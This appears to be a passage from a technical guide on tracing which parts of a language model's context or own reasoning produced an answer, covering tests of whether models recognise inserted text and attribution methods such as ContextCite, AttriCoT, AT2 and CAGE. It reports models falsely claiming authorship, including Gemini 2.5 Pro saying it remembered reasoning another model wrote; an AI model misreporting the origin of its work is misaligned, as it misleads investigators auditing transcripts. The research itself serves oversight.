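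This check requires knowing the sampling settings, because sampling at a lower temperature picks likely tokens more often, which pushes the average below zero. It can also miss outside text that the model can easily predict, such as a famous quotation or a passage copied from earlier in the context. A single sentence contains few tokens, so chance can easily hide the difference.

G. and Lindsey tested simple questions on models well behind the current frontier. They reported averages over many tokens and did not test agent transcripts, in which the model's own text alternates with files and tool results. It is still unknown how often a replay could correctly label a single sentence in such a transcript.

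### Asking the model whether it wrote the text

An investigator without access to the weights can ask the model whether it wrote a passage, though this measures something different from entropy. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food", prefilled the start of some answers with a specific topic such as haggis, and then asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. In the five subject areas where this worked reliably, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

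The researchers then replaced the cached states of the user's request with states from a request that had asked for haggis directly. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it. So the verdict seems to depend on a late comparison between the answer and a plan stored with the request. The internal measure of surprise that influences entropy did not affect the verdict. Lindsey (2026) likewise found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models check text against their earlier intentions. A prefill that matches what the model was going to say might therefore go unnoticed.

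Wang and colleagues tested newer models on harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, either as reasoning, as the start of an answer, or as a complete earlier turn. In the main test, the same model had written this text in a separate session, where it was told to argue for that option. The model therefore had to recognise that it had not written the text in this conversation, even though the style was its own.

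Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the answer openings and 9% of the earlier turns. It never flagged genuine text. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on inserted and genuine text, was between 55% and 68%. The baseline is 50%, which a model would score by always answering "me".

Stronger prompting raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%, but this rate is partly due to how the researchers had to insert it. Claude's service doesn't accept a prefill in the hidden reasoning, so they put the reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that opens a reasoning block. In 97% of the cases where the model detected the insertion, it cited an odd structure, mainly that tag. Someone who could edit the hidden reasoning would not leave this clue.

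The models also rarely detected insertions that imitated their normal answers. When the researchers wrote the insertions using five of these answers as examples, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell to 6% for reasoning and zero for the other two positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%.

Results on longer transcripts were erratic. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding tasks and 52% on everyday chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. When the question didn't mention that someone might have inserted text, nearly every model's accuracy dropped to about chance. The encoded identifiers that Inspect had added shifted Opus 4.5's answers on chats by 24 percentage points.

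GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were also more likely to say they had written a coding transcript if the task had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a bug fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, replied "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite tendency on coding tasks and answered "not me" even for most of its own successful work.

Models are worse still at identifying which part of a turn someone changed. In a further test with 14 models, Opus 4.6 was the best at rating replaced turns as more suspicious than original ones, but it scored only 0.12, where 1 is perfect, at picking out the inserted sentences. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that a turn didn't fit the conversation but flagged only one of the turn's 13 sentences, although all 13 came from another model.

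A preference for good writing causes similar errors. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether up to 21 models could recognise their own text from coding, summarising, conversation and safety questions. Models tended to claim the text they judged to be better as their own. Their accuracy was high when the other text came from a weaker model and below chance when it came from a stronger one. They did worse when the text appeared in the assistant's turn, which is where an investigator would usually need to know who wrote it. When a single text appeared there and the other possible author was an equally capable model, estimated accuracy was within five percentage points of chance for all 12 models tested this way.

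St. Amand and colleagues also trained models to claim another model's text as their own, using at most a few hundred examples. The training carried over to kinds of questions it had not included. Training can therefore make a model wrong about who wrote a text, whatever clues the text contains.

### Newer models

Recent models are much better at recognising authors in general. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models rarely attributed a text to themselves and guessed almost at random which of the ten had written it. A year later, Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and no list of candidates. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

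Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts from three models released before mid-2025, so success seems to depend on how long a model's writing has been public. This method would be little help with the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, since both are Claude models.

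Models from different companies are also harder to tell apart when one has learned from the other's output. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of its texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's output.

These tests used stories, articles and other documents, which averaged about 750 words in the comparison of human and AI writing, but an agent's note may be a single line. Even a correct answer of "Claude" doesn't show that the agent wrote the passage. Another Claude model might have supplied it as a prefill, or the agent might have fetched it from a web page that someone wrote with Claude.

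### How much weight to give a recovered label

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that someone inserted the opening of an answer, and the model says "me". If detection works as it did for Opus 4.5 in the preference test, the model misses 65% of such insertions and never flags genuine text. The chance of an insertion then falls to

0.10 × 0.65 / (0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 1) = 6.7%

The model caught only 9% of fakes when the text was a complete earlier turn. In that case, an answer of "me" lowers the chance that the text is fake only from 10% to 9.2%, so it is almost no evidence that the text is genuine.

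If false alarms never happened, as in the preference test, an answer of "not me" would be close to proof of an insertion. But with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would raise the chance of an insertion from 10% to only 44%, and the rate can be far higher, as it was when Opus 4.6 was asked about its own coding work. Before relying on such an answer, an investigator would need to measure the rate on genuine transcripts from the same model, harness and kind of task.

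A sudden rise in surprise or a "not me" answer is still a reasonable cue to look for a missing edit record or a retry. If the investigator finds neither, the span should keep the label "unknown". The investigator can then run the trace twice, once treating the span as the model's own text and once as outside text, and report both results if they differ.

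## Measuring the direct influence of each piece

Once the spans have origin labels, the investigator can use a base scorer to measure each span's direct influence on the target. Most base scorers come from older work on classifiers. Walker and Ewetz explain that these scorers work for language models because a model choosing its next token is in effect classifying the text so far, with each token in the vocabulary as a possible class.

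### Removing one span at a time

The simplest test of a span is to delete it and see how much less likely the target becomes. If C is the text before the target Y, the leave-one-out score of span sᵢ is

aᵢ = log p(Y | C) − log p(Y | C without sᵢ)

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and deleting one sentence of its notes lowers that to 0.4. The sentence's score is log 0.8 − log 0.4 ≈ 0.69. A negative score would mean that the sentence made the answer less likely.

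The investigator can delete any span from the transcript, whoever wrote it, while leaving the words between that span and the target unchanged. The investigator then replays the edited transcript with the target's words in place. This requires log-probabilities for text the investigator supplies, so a service that returns them only for newly generated text isn't enough.

A context with n spans takes n + 1 passes through the model, which is slow for a long transcript and a large model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made the calculation more than 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts:

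- They reused the model's cached states for everything before the deleted span. This saves about half the computation in theory and made their runs 1.6 times faster in practice.
- They scored whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences of the highest-scoring paragraphs. For Llama 70B, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- They let a smaller model from the same family do the scoring. The correlation with the 70B model's scores was 0.94 for an 8B model and 0.88 for a 1B model.

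Liu and colleagues tested all this on questions about supplied documents. A small model might be a worse stand-in for a larger one when the spans are the larger model's reasoning, because the small model would be less likely to write that reasoning itself.

Deleting a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie, but deleting the middle sentence makes it refer to John. The same can easily happen in written reasoning, which is full of phrases like "so this gives" and "the second case".

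### Fitting a model to random removals

ContextCite deletes many spans at once. It keeps or drops each span with equal probability, measures the probability of the original response given the remaining text, and repeats this with new random deletions. It then fits a linear model that predicts the response's probability from which spans are present. Each span's weight in this model is its attribution score.

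Write v for a list with a 1 for each span kept and a 0 for each span dropped. ContextCite converts the response's probability p into log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better. It then picks the weights w and a constant b that minimise

∑ⱼ (log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) − b − w·vⱼ)² + λ ∑ᵢ |wᵢ|

where j runs over the random removals. The second term, known as a LASSO penalty, pushes small weights to exactly zero.

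The method needs so few passes because of the penalty. Most statements depend on only a few sentences. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about Wikipedia articles, 95% of its statements had at most six sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of influential spans, but only with the logarithm of the total number of spans. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The same removals can be reused for every statement in the response.

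Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared methods by deleting the sentences each method scored highest and measuring how far the response's log-probability fell. On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals generally matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity.

As published, ContextCite holds the earlier part of the reply fixed and gives it no score. If a model reads that someone was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may appear to have no source, because the birth year is always available in the first. An investigator could add the model's own earlier text to the list of spans in the regression. But a chain of reasoning with a random half of its steps missing is unlike anything the model would write, so its response to that text may not be a good guide to what happened in the original transcript.

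### Scoring every step of the reasoning

AttriCoT stays closer to the original text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the prompt into units x₁ to x_S and the output into units y₁ to y_T, which include the reasoning steps and the final answer. They model the log-probability of each output unit, averaged over its tokens, as a sum of contributions from the units before it:

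log-probability of yₜ ≈ γₜ + ∑ₛ αₛₜ·[xₛ present] + ∑_{τ<t} β_{τt}·[y_τ present]

Each bracket equals 1 if the unit is in the context and 0 if it isn't. The α scores measure the influence of the prompt, and the β scores measure the influence of text the model generated earlier.

By default, AttriCoT removes each unit once and replays the rest. Removing step 3 shows its effect on every later step, so S + T removals are enough to score all the output units. With S = 40 prompt sentences and T = 160 trace steps, that is 200 removals. Repeating the removals separately for each step would take 19,120.

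With this default design, and without the optional LASSO penalty, the regression returns the leave-one-out scores. Each removal changes only one bracket, so a span's coefficient must equal the drop caused by removing it. The linear model matters only when the investigator adds removals of several units at once. Wei and colleagues also removed S + T random pairs, which doubled the computation and improved the results slightly.

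The tests of AttriCoT used reasoning by four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each output unit, they removed the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of the total, and measured the area under the curve of the falling log-probability. One rival method, from *Thought Anchors*, masks one sentence at a time and measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens shifts. The other asks a language model to rank the units. The table gives the range of AttriCoT's lead across the four models, in each case over the better version of the rival.

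| Dataset | Lead over sentence masking | Lead over prompting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3% to 19% | 41% to 131% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 10% to 17% | 46% to 87% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 9% to 16% | 48% to 114% |
| GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science) | 12% to 21% | 40% to 118% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | −0.2% to 4% | 31% to 107% |

Sentence masking scored best only for Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, and only narrowly. The comparison somewhat favours AttriCoT, which ranks units by the same quantity the test measures, the fall in log-probability. Prompting a model to identify the sentences that mattered is a poor substitute for removing them. It did much worse even with GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model than those that wrote the reasoning.

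The scores also show that reliance on the prompt changes along a trace. At the start, the average prompt unit had much more influence than the average earlier unit of any kind. Its relative influence fell until 20% to 40% of the way through, then rose to a second peak between 50% and 80%. This peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models were checking a provisional answer against the question at that peak, but have not confirmed this.

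### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the target's score would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all earlier tokens, in both the model's own text and outside text. The investigator then adds up the sizes of the gradients in each span. This method requires the model's weights and more memory than a replay.

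The weakness is that a tiny change can behave very differently from a deletion. If z is the logit of the chosen token and p its probability, then

∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p

For a token with a probability of 0.999, this slope is 0.001. The gradients of the token's log-probability with respect to the earlier text can therefore be tiny, even if deleting a sentence from that text would make the token unlikely. Gradient magnitudes also have no sign, so a span that made the token less likely can get a high score.

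Integrated Gradients, the method Nguyen used, avoids the flat region by adding up gradients along a path. It scores the model's own earlier text only if the investigator lets that text vary. Each step on the path requires a forward and a backward pass, and each new target needs its own path, so fifty path steps for each of 160 reasoning steps would take 8,000 pairs of passes. The points along the path are also numerical blends that don't correspond to actual text, and Nguyen's large completeness errors show that a model can respond to them very irregularly.

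*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested plain gradients on 60 mistakes by language models, masking the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred its wrong token. This worked in 58 cases with gradients and in all 60 with each of two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The gradient scores were also spread over more tokens. When a model broke an instruction to write a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas, the strongest gradients were on words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

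### Attention

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every new token, each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can attend to. Averaging these weights over all heads and layers gives each earlier token a score, and this takes only a single replay of the text. The model's earlier output receives attention in the same way as the prompt.

Average attention is an unreliable guide to influence. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) notes that attention weights can often change without much effect on the prediction. In the ContextCite tests, average attention performed almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini, so an investigator can't assume it will work on a new model.

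One reason is that attention heads have different functions. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the match report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaged over all heads, attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

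Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. The score of span s is

a(s) = ∑_ℓ ∑_h θ_{ℓh} · Attn_{ℓh}(s)

where Attn_{ℓh}(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to the span, averaged over the target's tokens. The coefficients θ all start equal, which is the same as plain averaging. Training then adjusts them until the scores predict the effects of random removals as well as possible. With 2,000 examples and 32 removals for each, training costs about 64,000 forward passes.

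After training, scoring with AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 responses, AT2 has used less total compute, including training, than ContextCite with 32 removals per response. Each model needs its own coefficients, but coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

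AT2 was about as accurate as a ContextCite-style linear model fitted separately to each example with many removals, and consistently more accurate than average attention or gradients. This also held for reasoning text, in a test where DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B answered 400 questions each from DROP, which asks for calculations from a passage, and Global Opinions QA, which asks about world issues. AT2 scored how much spans of the model's reasoning, and of any passage it had received, influenced the sentences of its final response. The test did not cover the influence of one reasoning step on another, so an investigator who wants those scores should first compare some of them with actual removals.

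### Splitting a prediction by source

The scorers so far compare pieces of text, but a token can also come from knowledge stored in the model's weights. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides each generated token's probability among seven sources: the query, the retrieved text, past tokens of the response, the latest token, the feed-forward layers (where much of a model's factual knowledge is thought to be stored), the final normalisation step, and the initial embedding. From the second token of the response onward, the past tokens and the latest token together make up the model's own text.

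A transformer builds its prediction by adding each component's output in turn to a running list of numbers. TPA converts this list into a probability for the chosen token before and after each component, and credits the component with the difference. Because each difference starts where the last one ended, the credits add up exactly to the final probability. TPA then divides each attention block's credit among its heads, and each head's credit among the text sources according to its attention weights.

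TPA's total is exact, but the way it divides that total can still be wrong. It divides a block's credit among the heads using the exponential of each head's effect on the logit. Because the exponential is always positive, a head that lowered the probability still gets positive credit if the block as a whole raised it. The last division also relies on attention weights, which have the problems already described.

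Lu and colleagues used the credits to detect hallucinations, which they define as content inconsistent with the retrieved text. They averaged the seven credits separately for nouns, numerals and other parts of speech, then trained a classifier on these averages. The table shows F1 scores, with a maximum of 1, which combine the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that were correct.

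| Model | RAGTruth: TPA | RAGTruth: best rival | Dolly: TPA | Dolly: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.87 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | – |

The labels for Qwen3-8B came from Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human annotators on 82% of a set of Llama2 responses. The detection results are good, but they don't test attribution directly, because a credit can help predict hallucinations without measuring what caused them. The patterns also differ between models. A large credit from the final normalisation step on numerals was a sign of hallucination in Llama2-7B but of a correct answer in Llama2-13B.

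TPA needs full access to the model's internals and takes about 20 seconds per response. It gives a single total for all past tokens, so it can show that a date came mainly from the model's own earlier text, but not which sentence it came from.

### When the same fact appears twice

Suppose a fact appears in the user's prompt and again in the model's notes, and the model then uses it in an answer. With invented numbers, the answer's probability depends on which copies are present:

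| Copies in the context | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.1 | 0.90 |
| Notes only | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Prompt only | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| Neither | −4.0 | 0.02 |

The answer clearly depends on the fact, but leave-one-out gives the prompt copy a score of only 0.1 and the notes 0.2, because removing either copy leaves the other in place. With both copies removed, AttriCoT's default linear model would predict a log-probability of −0.4, but the actual value is −4.0.

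Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case better. They add the spans to the context in every possible order and average how much each span raises the score when it arrives:

prompt copy: (3.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 1.9

notes: (3.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 2.0

The first number in each sum is the gain when that copy is added first, and the second is the gain when the other copy is already there. The two credits add up to 3.9, the full difference between having both copies and having neither. Leave-one-out accounts for only 0.3 of that difference.

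The same problem arises wherever contributors overlap. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) notes that two copyright owners with nearly identical data in a training set could both get almost no royalties under leave-one-out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the problem with cloned AI agents, where removing one leaves its clone to do the same work.

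A model's own earlier text usually contains duplicates. A contract may state a date only once, but a model that uses the date usually writes it down first, and may then repeat it in a plan, a check and a draft of the answer. Each repetition lowers the leave-one-out scores of the others, so a fact can look less important the more often the model has written it.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (*One Fact, Many Places*, 2026) measured the effect in long documents, where a chart and a paragraph often give the same figure. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they covered either the passage marked as the source or every known copy of the fact. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

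| Model | Marked source covered | All known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed the same in the first test but changed in the second. Covering random lines of the same area changed far fewer. The effect was large in every model, although each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions, all chosen because the fact had a copy. Some answers stayed the same even in the second test because the figure was still visible in a chart or logo.

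Duplicates also distort ContextCite's scores, though less than they distort leave-one-out's. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text model, the marked source received about a third of its usual score if copies were present. The copies together received about as much as a single source normally would. In the invented example, a linear fit to the log-probabilities gives the same values as the Shapley method, 1.9 and 2.0, when there are two copies and every combination is equally common.

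The two methods diverge as the number of copies grows. Suppose any one of k copies of a fact is enough for the answer, and removing them all lowers the answer's score by D. Each copy's Shapley value is D/k. Its weight in a linear fit to random removals is about D/2ᵏ⁻¹, because removing a copy changes the score only when all the others are missing too. With six copies, the Shapley value is D/6 and the linear weight is about D/32. There is also about a 60% chance that none of 32 random removals drops all six copies, in which case the data show no effect from the fact.

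Plain gradients tend to fail in the same way as leave-one-out, because slightly changing one copy has little effect while the other is intact. Integrated Gradients fades out both copies together, and would also give 1.9 and 2.0 if the score varied linearly with the strength of each copy. If the investigator holds the notes fixed, the prompt's credit drops back to 0.1.

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for a whole transcript, because n spans have 2ⁿ combinations, so even twenty spans need over a million passes. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out a reasonable choice when computation is limited, but not when accuracy matters more.

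A practical compromise is to find the copies of a fact and remove them all at once. In the invented example, this takes one extra pass and shows a drop of 3.9, far more than the 0.3 estimated from the separate scores. If the investigator also wants to divide the credit among four copies, there are only 16 combinations to test.

A search for copies can usefully start with the links between them in a well-kept log. Searching for the exact words finds many copies but also unrelated text. When Yuan and colleagues masked every block containing a matching string, only 27% of the extra blocks were real copies. Having a model check each candidate raised the share to 61%, but the check also missed some real copies. A model's restatements may be even harder to find, since they can change the wording completely.

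Removing every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. Shapley values don't show this either, because they divide the credit according to a fairness rule. They also treat the two copies as independent, so they include a case where the fact is in the notes but not in the prompt. The model would probably never have written that note if the fact hadn't been in the prompt. Connecting the note to the prompt requires passing scores back through the model's own text.

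### Choosing a scorer

| Task | Scorer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One target and a few dozen spans | Leave-one-out | One pass per span |
| One target and hundreds of spans | ContextCite, or leave-one-out by paragraph and then by sentence | Often 32 to 256 passes for ContextCite |
| Every step of a reasoning trace | AttriCoT | One pass per unit for the whole trace |
| A few targets, scored token by token | Integrated Gradients | Tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes per target |
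| Thousands of responses from one model | AT2 | About 64,000 passes once, then less than one per target |
| Flagging answers that depart from retrieved text | TPA | About 20 seconds per response, plus labelled examples for training |

The methods in the first three rows need only log-probabilities for supplied text, while the others need the model's weights. If neither is available, the investigator can score the transcript with an open-weight model instead. The high correlations that Liu and colleagues found were between models of the same family, so scores from an unrelated model are more useful for deciding what to examine than as evidence.

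For a long agent run, it makes sense to score whole calls first and then the sentences within the important ones. This saves many passes, but it can fail when two calls contain the same fact. Both may get low scores, and the investigator would then discard them before reaching the sentence that matters. Before discarding any calls, it is worth using a few passes to test the effect of removing groups that mention the same names, dates or figures.

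## Following influence back through the model's reasoning

Flat attribution applies a base scorer to the answer only once. When a model reasons before it answers, this method usually assigns most of the credit to the reasoning, as it did to the notes in the dishwasher example.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how much of the credit for an answer goes to the model's written reasoning. They gave Qwen-3 8B a retrieval task that requires finding several linked facts in a long text, and the model answered correctly both with and without reasoning. When it reasoned, the reasoning received about 80% of the credit, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer.

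Giving the prompt a small share of the score would do little harm if the right parts of the prompt still ranked highest. The researchers therefore ranked only the prompt's tokens and measured what percentage of the tokens the model needed were in the top tenth. It was 26% when the model answered directly and under 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would put about 10% of them there, so after reasoning the scores were no better than chance.

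This pilot used a single example, but larger tests with 100 examples per task showed the same weakness. When the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, such as X₂ = X₁, removing one sentence at a time found only 1% to 6% of the needed tokens. This is likely because the model had restated the assignments in its reasoning, so removing the originals made little difference to the answer.

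Recursive attribution is meant to avoid this by tracing the influential reasoning back to its own sources.

### Building the graph

Walker and Ewetz do this for all the generated spans at once with a method called CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It works with any base scorer. The attribution graph has a node for each span and a weighted link from each earlier span to every later generated span it influenced. CAGE has four steps:

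1. Score every generated span against everything before it, including the model's own text. The results form a table T, in which Tᵢⱼ is the direct influence of span j on span i.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that the scores become shares that add up to 1.
4. Pass the shares back along the links until they reach the prompt.

Steps 2 and 3 turn the table T into a matrix A:

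Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / ∑ₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

The rows for the prompt are all zero, because the graph doesn't try to explain where the prompt came from. The influence along a path is the product of the shares on its links. Multiplying A by itself adds up these products, so A² covers all paths with two links, A³ all paths with three, and so on. The total influence of every span on every later one is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

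where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a limited number of terms because text can influence only later text, so no path has more links than there are generated spans. To explain several output sentences together, CAGE adds up their rows in Y.

If the base scorer works on tokens, CAGE averages the token scores for each pair of sentences. An investigator who has already run AttriCoT can skip the first step, because the α and β scores that Wei and colleagues compute for the prompt and the model's own text form such a table.

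### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three sentences, p₁, p₂ and p₃. The model writes two reasoning steps, g₁ and g₂, and then the answer g₃. After step 3, the shares are as follows (all numbers in this example are invented):

| Span to explain | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | – | – |
| g₂ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | – |
| g₃ (the answer) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

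Flat attribution uses only the last row and discards the credit for the model's own text. That leaves 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 for the prompt, or 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 after rescaling, so the sentence p₃ appears to matter most.

To trace the credit further, start with the latest reasoning step, g₂, which has 0.60. Its row divides this into 0.06 for p₁, 0.06 for p₂, 0.18 for p₃ and 0.30 for g₁. The step g₁ already had 0.20, so it now has 0.50. This is the total influence of g₁ on the answer, compared with a direct influence of 0.20. Its own row then sends 0.40 to p₁ and 0.10 to p₂:

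p₁: 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.51

p₂: 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.21

p₃: 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28

Now p₁ is the top source. It barely affected the answer directly, but the model based g₁ mostly on p₁ and then based half of g₂ on g₁. Working backwards gives the same result as the matrix formula and takes less computation for a single target.

Walker and Ewetz also give a one-line sum for a single target. It takes the target's row and adds each earlier row, multiplied by the target's direct share for that row's span. This sum covers only paths with one or two links, while the matrix formula also covers longer ones. In the example, the sum misses the 0.30 that passes through both g₁ and g₂, so p₁, p₂ and p₃ get 0.27, 0.15 and 0.28, and p₃ narrowly stays first.

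The 0.51 is a share of the credit and doesn't predict what would happen if p₁ were missing. Without p₁, the model might have written different reasoning and still reached the same answer.

### Credit that starts with the model

Every row for the model's own text adds up to 1, so that text passes on all the credit it receives. CAGE would therefore trace 100% of any answer to the prompt, even an answer the model made up. In the dishwasher example with the mistaken "May" in the notes, CAGE would trace that month to the contract and the rest of the prompt. The contract probably led the model to write a date, but the wrong month came from the model.

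The graph therefore needs another source to represent what the model contributes through trained knowledge and chance in sampling. Suppose this source supplied 0.4 of g₁, and the prompt supplied the other 0.6, split between p₁ (0.48) and p₂ (0.12) in the same proportions as before. The total influence of g₁ on the answer is 0.5, so the model's share of the answer is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The other shares are 0.35 for p₁, 0.17 for p₂ and 0.28 for p₃.

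Estimating the 0.4 is the hard part. Replaying the span with the earlier text removed is safer than using AttriCoT's constant γ. Wei and colleagues interpret γ as the log-probability of a span with nothing before it, so a high γ suggests that the model would have been likely to write the span anyway. But the default version of AttriCoT never measures this probability directly. It extrapolates from removing one unit at a time, which goes wrong when the context contains two copies of a fact, so a fact the model had read could be attributed to the model itself.

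Converting a log-probability to a share requires a baseline. One option is a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which for 100,000 tokens gives each token a log-probability of −11.5. If a token in g₁ has a log-probability of −5.5 with no context and −0.5 with the full context (invented values), the model accounts for 6 of the 11 nats gained over guessing, or 55%. Much of that would be grammar and common phrasing, so the calculation is more useful if the investigator limits it to names, dates and figures.

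Facts that are in the model's context and were also learned in training are the hardest to trace, because the text can be removed from the context but the trained knowledge can't be deleted. The methods that Trinh and colleagues tested distinguished the two sources little better than chance, even though two of the methods compared their scores with a no-context baseline.

Afendulev and colleagues treat a model's reply about where its answer came from as a separate claim about how it produced the answer, so asking the model does not establish the source. Paired examples like those in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, where only one source is available at a time, could at least help calibrate an estimate of the source.

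Resampling a step can test how much it depended on chance. If the model writes the same step in nearly every resample, chance probably had little effect on the original.

Often the investigator only needs to know how large the model's share must be to change the conclusion. In the example, p₁ ranks above p₃ unless the model supplied more than 57.5% of g₁. If a replay without context gives the step almost no probability, a share that large is implausible and the investigator can keep the ranking.

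### How much CAGE improves the scores

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with flat attribution on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used five base scorers. Three replaced or removed text, one was Integrated Gradients, and one multiplied Integrated Gradients by attention. There were three kinds of task:

- Facts: the prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia and asks for three of them. The researchers supplied the list of three themselves, so in this task the "generated" text was really a prefill. The target was two of the three claims.
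- Math: arithmetic word problems, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted as distractors. The target was the final sentence of the model's solution.
- MorehopQA: questions that require extracting information from a long text and then reasoning about it, such as counting letters in the first name of a film's director.

The main test removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the output fell. CAGE beat flat attribution in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math.

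The gain from CAGE depended heavily on the base scorer. It reached 37% for a scorer that replaces sentences with another model's predictions. With a scorer that varies the length of the context, one result on Facts went from 0.185 to 0.184, where lower is better. CAGE can be worth using with any of the five scorers, but the improvement may be small for some of them.

A second test used only the Math problems, where the researchers knew which prompt sentences mattered. It measured "attribution coverage", the proportion of these sentences whose score lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times an even share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%.

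Attribution coverage is a poor measure of accuracy because it rewards spreading credit evenly. If all three prompt sentences in the worked example matter, an even share is one third, and scores between 0.167 and 0.5 count as correct. The flat scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 all fall within that range, so flat attribution gets a perfect 1. CAGE's 0.51 for p₁ is just outside it, so CAGE gets only 0.67, although it identified the top source and flat attribution didn't. Passing credit through several steps also tends to even it out, because each step mixes several sources, and this may account for some of the 40%.

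One of the paper's illustrations has a similar weakness. A model's output lists facts 2, 3 and 5 from the prompt, and the target is the last two. CAGE also gives some credit to fact 2, which Walker and Ewetz interpret as the model keeping track of what it has already listed. That is plausible, since avoiding repeats requires it, but CAGE would credit fact 2 if the first listed sentence influenced the others at all, for any reason.

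The matrix calculation is fast. Nearly all the time goes into filling the table, which is slowest with scorers that handle one target token at a time. According to Pan and colleagues, following a chain of a few hundred reasoning tokens this way takes hours on a single GPU.

### Scoring a whole span at once

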